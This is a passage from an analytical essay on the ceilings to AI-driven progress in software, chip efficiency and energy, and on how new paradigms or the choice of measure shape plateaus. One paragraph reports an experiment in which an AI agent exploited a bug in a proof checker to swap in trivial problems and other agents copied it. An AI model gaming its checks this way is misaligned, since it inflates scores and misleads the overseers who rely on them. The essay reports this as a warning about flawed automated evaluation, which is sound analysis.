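Forethought's estimate of the limit for software starts from the human brain, which does about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then still a future model, would take 10^29 calculations to train. If both kinds of calculation were equally useful, matching the brain would make training 100,000 times more efficient. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might multiply that gain by another 10^4 to 10^10, for a total of 10^9 to 10^15.

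Most of this range is guesswork. The additional factor comes from Davidson and Houlden, who based it partly on interviewees' guesses about how far efficiency could rise above the brain's level. They call their estimates of the limits "especially speculative".

The limits on chips have a firmer basis. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the least energy a chip could use to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current, assuming it uses CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. For switching alone, they assumed 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per calculation and a minimum energy for each switch, which gives between 3 × 10^14 and 10^18 calculations per joule. Their central estimate for all three uses of energy combined was 4.7 × 10^15 calculations per joule, about 200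 times the efficiency of processors in 2023.

Chips don't seem to have used much of that room since then. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the peak efficiency of Nvidia's 2024 B200 chip at about 4 × 10^13 calculations per joule and that of its 2026 successor, the R200, at 2.5 × 10^13. The newer chip is faster but draws more power. By these figures, CMOS could still improve by a factor of roughly 120 to 190. Real workloads fall well below peak efficiency because of cooling, idle time and moving data, so reducing that waste would bring further gains.

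A different kind of chip could go further. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Forethought assumes ten erasures per calculation, which puts the limit on energy efficiency about 3 million times above current chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible designs from their estimate.

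Forethought assumes, for chip production, that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would power 300,000 times as many chips. These are physical limits, and money, regulation or public opposition could stop growth much sooner.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Number of doublings |
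|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 (range 10^9 to 10^15) | 40 (30 to 50) |
| Chip technology, CMOS | about 200-fold | 8 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | about 3 million-fold | 22 |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | about 300,000-fold | 18 |

Whether these ceilings matter depends on how quickly research approaches them. In the earlier example with a first doubling of six months, software research on fixed hardware would complete 40 doublings in about 7 years if r were 1.2. If r were 0.8, it would take about 290 years, and most people would say the field had levelled off long before it came near its ceiling.

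The height of the ceiling is very uncertain, but this has much less effect on when growth would reach it if research accelerates. With r at 1.2, software would complete 30 doublings after 6.5 years and 50 after 7.2. These times would be longer if there were a minimum generation time. If no doubling could take less than six weeks, 40 doublings would take about 8 years.

### How a new paradigm raises the ceiling

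A ceiling set by a particular kind of algorithm or chip lasts only as long as researchers keep using it. In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough raises the ceiling and makes further progress easier again. Suppose that, on the model's logarithmic scale, a field is 90% of the way to its ceiling and a breakthrough raises that ceiling by half. The remaining distance becomes six times as long, so σ falls to a sixth of its value and the reproduction number rises sixfold. A loop with a reproduction number of 0.3 would jump to 1.8 and start amplifying itself again.

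Several breakthroughs could produce a series of accelerations and plateaus, much like the cycles that Lu and co-authors report in computer science. Genewein and colleagues expect new paradigms to appear mainly in response to the limits of old ones. If so, a plateau would push companies to look for an alternative, but it could last until they found one.

AI researchers could end a plateau themselves only if a better paradigm exists. The brain is some evidence that one does, since it seems to learn from far fewer calculations than current models. For hardware, a new design may not be enough. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's structure, but *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) points out that those made with digital CMOS can't exceed the physical limits of CMOS. A new kind of device would also need new manufacturing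 methods, which can take a very long time to develop.

AI would also have to think of the new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones. They think a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But they also list several major results that AI has produced in mathematics, including a proof about when solutions to a version of the equations for fluid flow become infinite. These results show that AI can go well beyond what people already know. They are weaker evidence that it can invent a new paradigm, because people had already posed the problems.

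Finally, AI would have to recognise when a new idea was better. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some agents reported the cheating. If automated research relied on a scoring system with such a flaw, scores would keep rising even though the research had stopped making progress.

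Accurate scores could also mislead. A design whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, might score worse than existing designs until someone tested it at full size.

### When the measure creates the plateau

The same progress can level off on one measure and go to infinity on another. Suppose an AI system fails at one task in 100, a later version fails at one in 1,000, and a third never fails. The success rate levels off, going from 99% to 99.9% to 100%, while the average number of tasks between failures grows from 100 to 1,000 to infinity.

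Ord gives a similar example to show that a measure can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Switching to a logarithmic scale, such as Elo points, has a milder effect, since it can't turn unlimited growth into a plateau.

The METR time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. METR's current tests can't measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Even with an endless supply of longer tasks, an infinite horizon would only mean that an AI could reliably complete that type of computer work at any length. The AI could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems could be much better at the same work, solving harder problems with less computing power.
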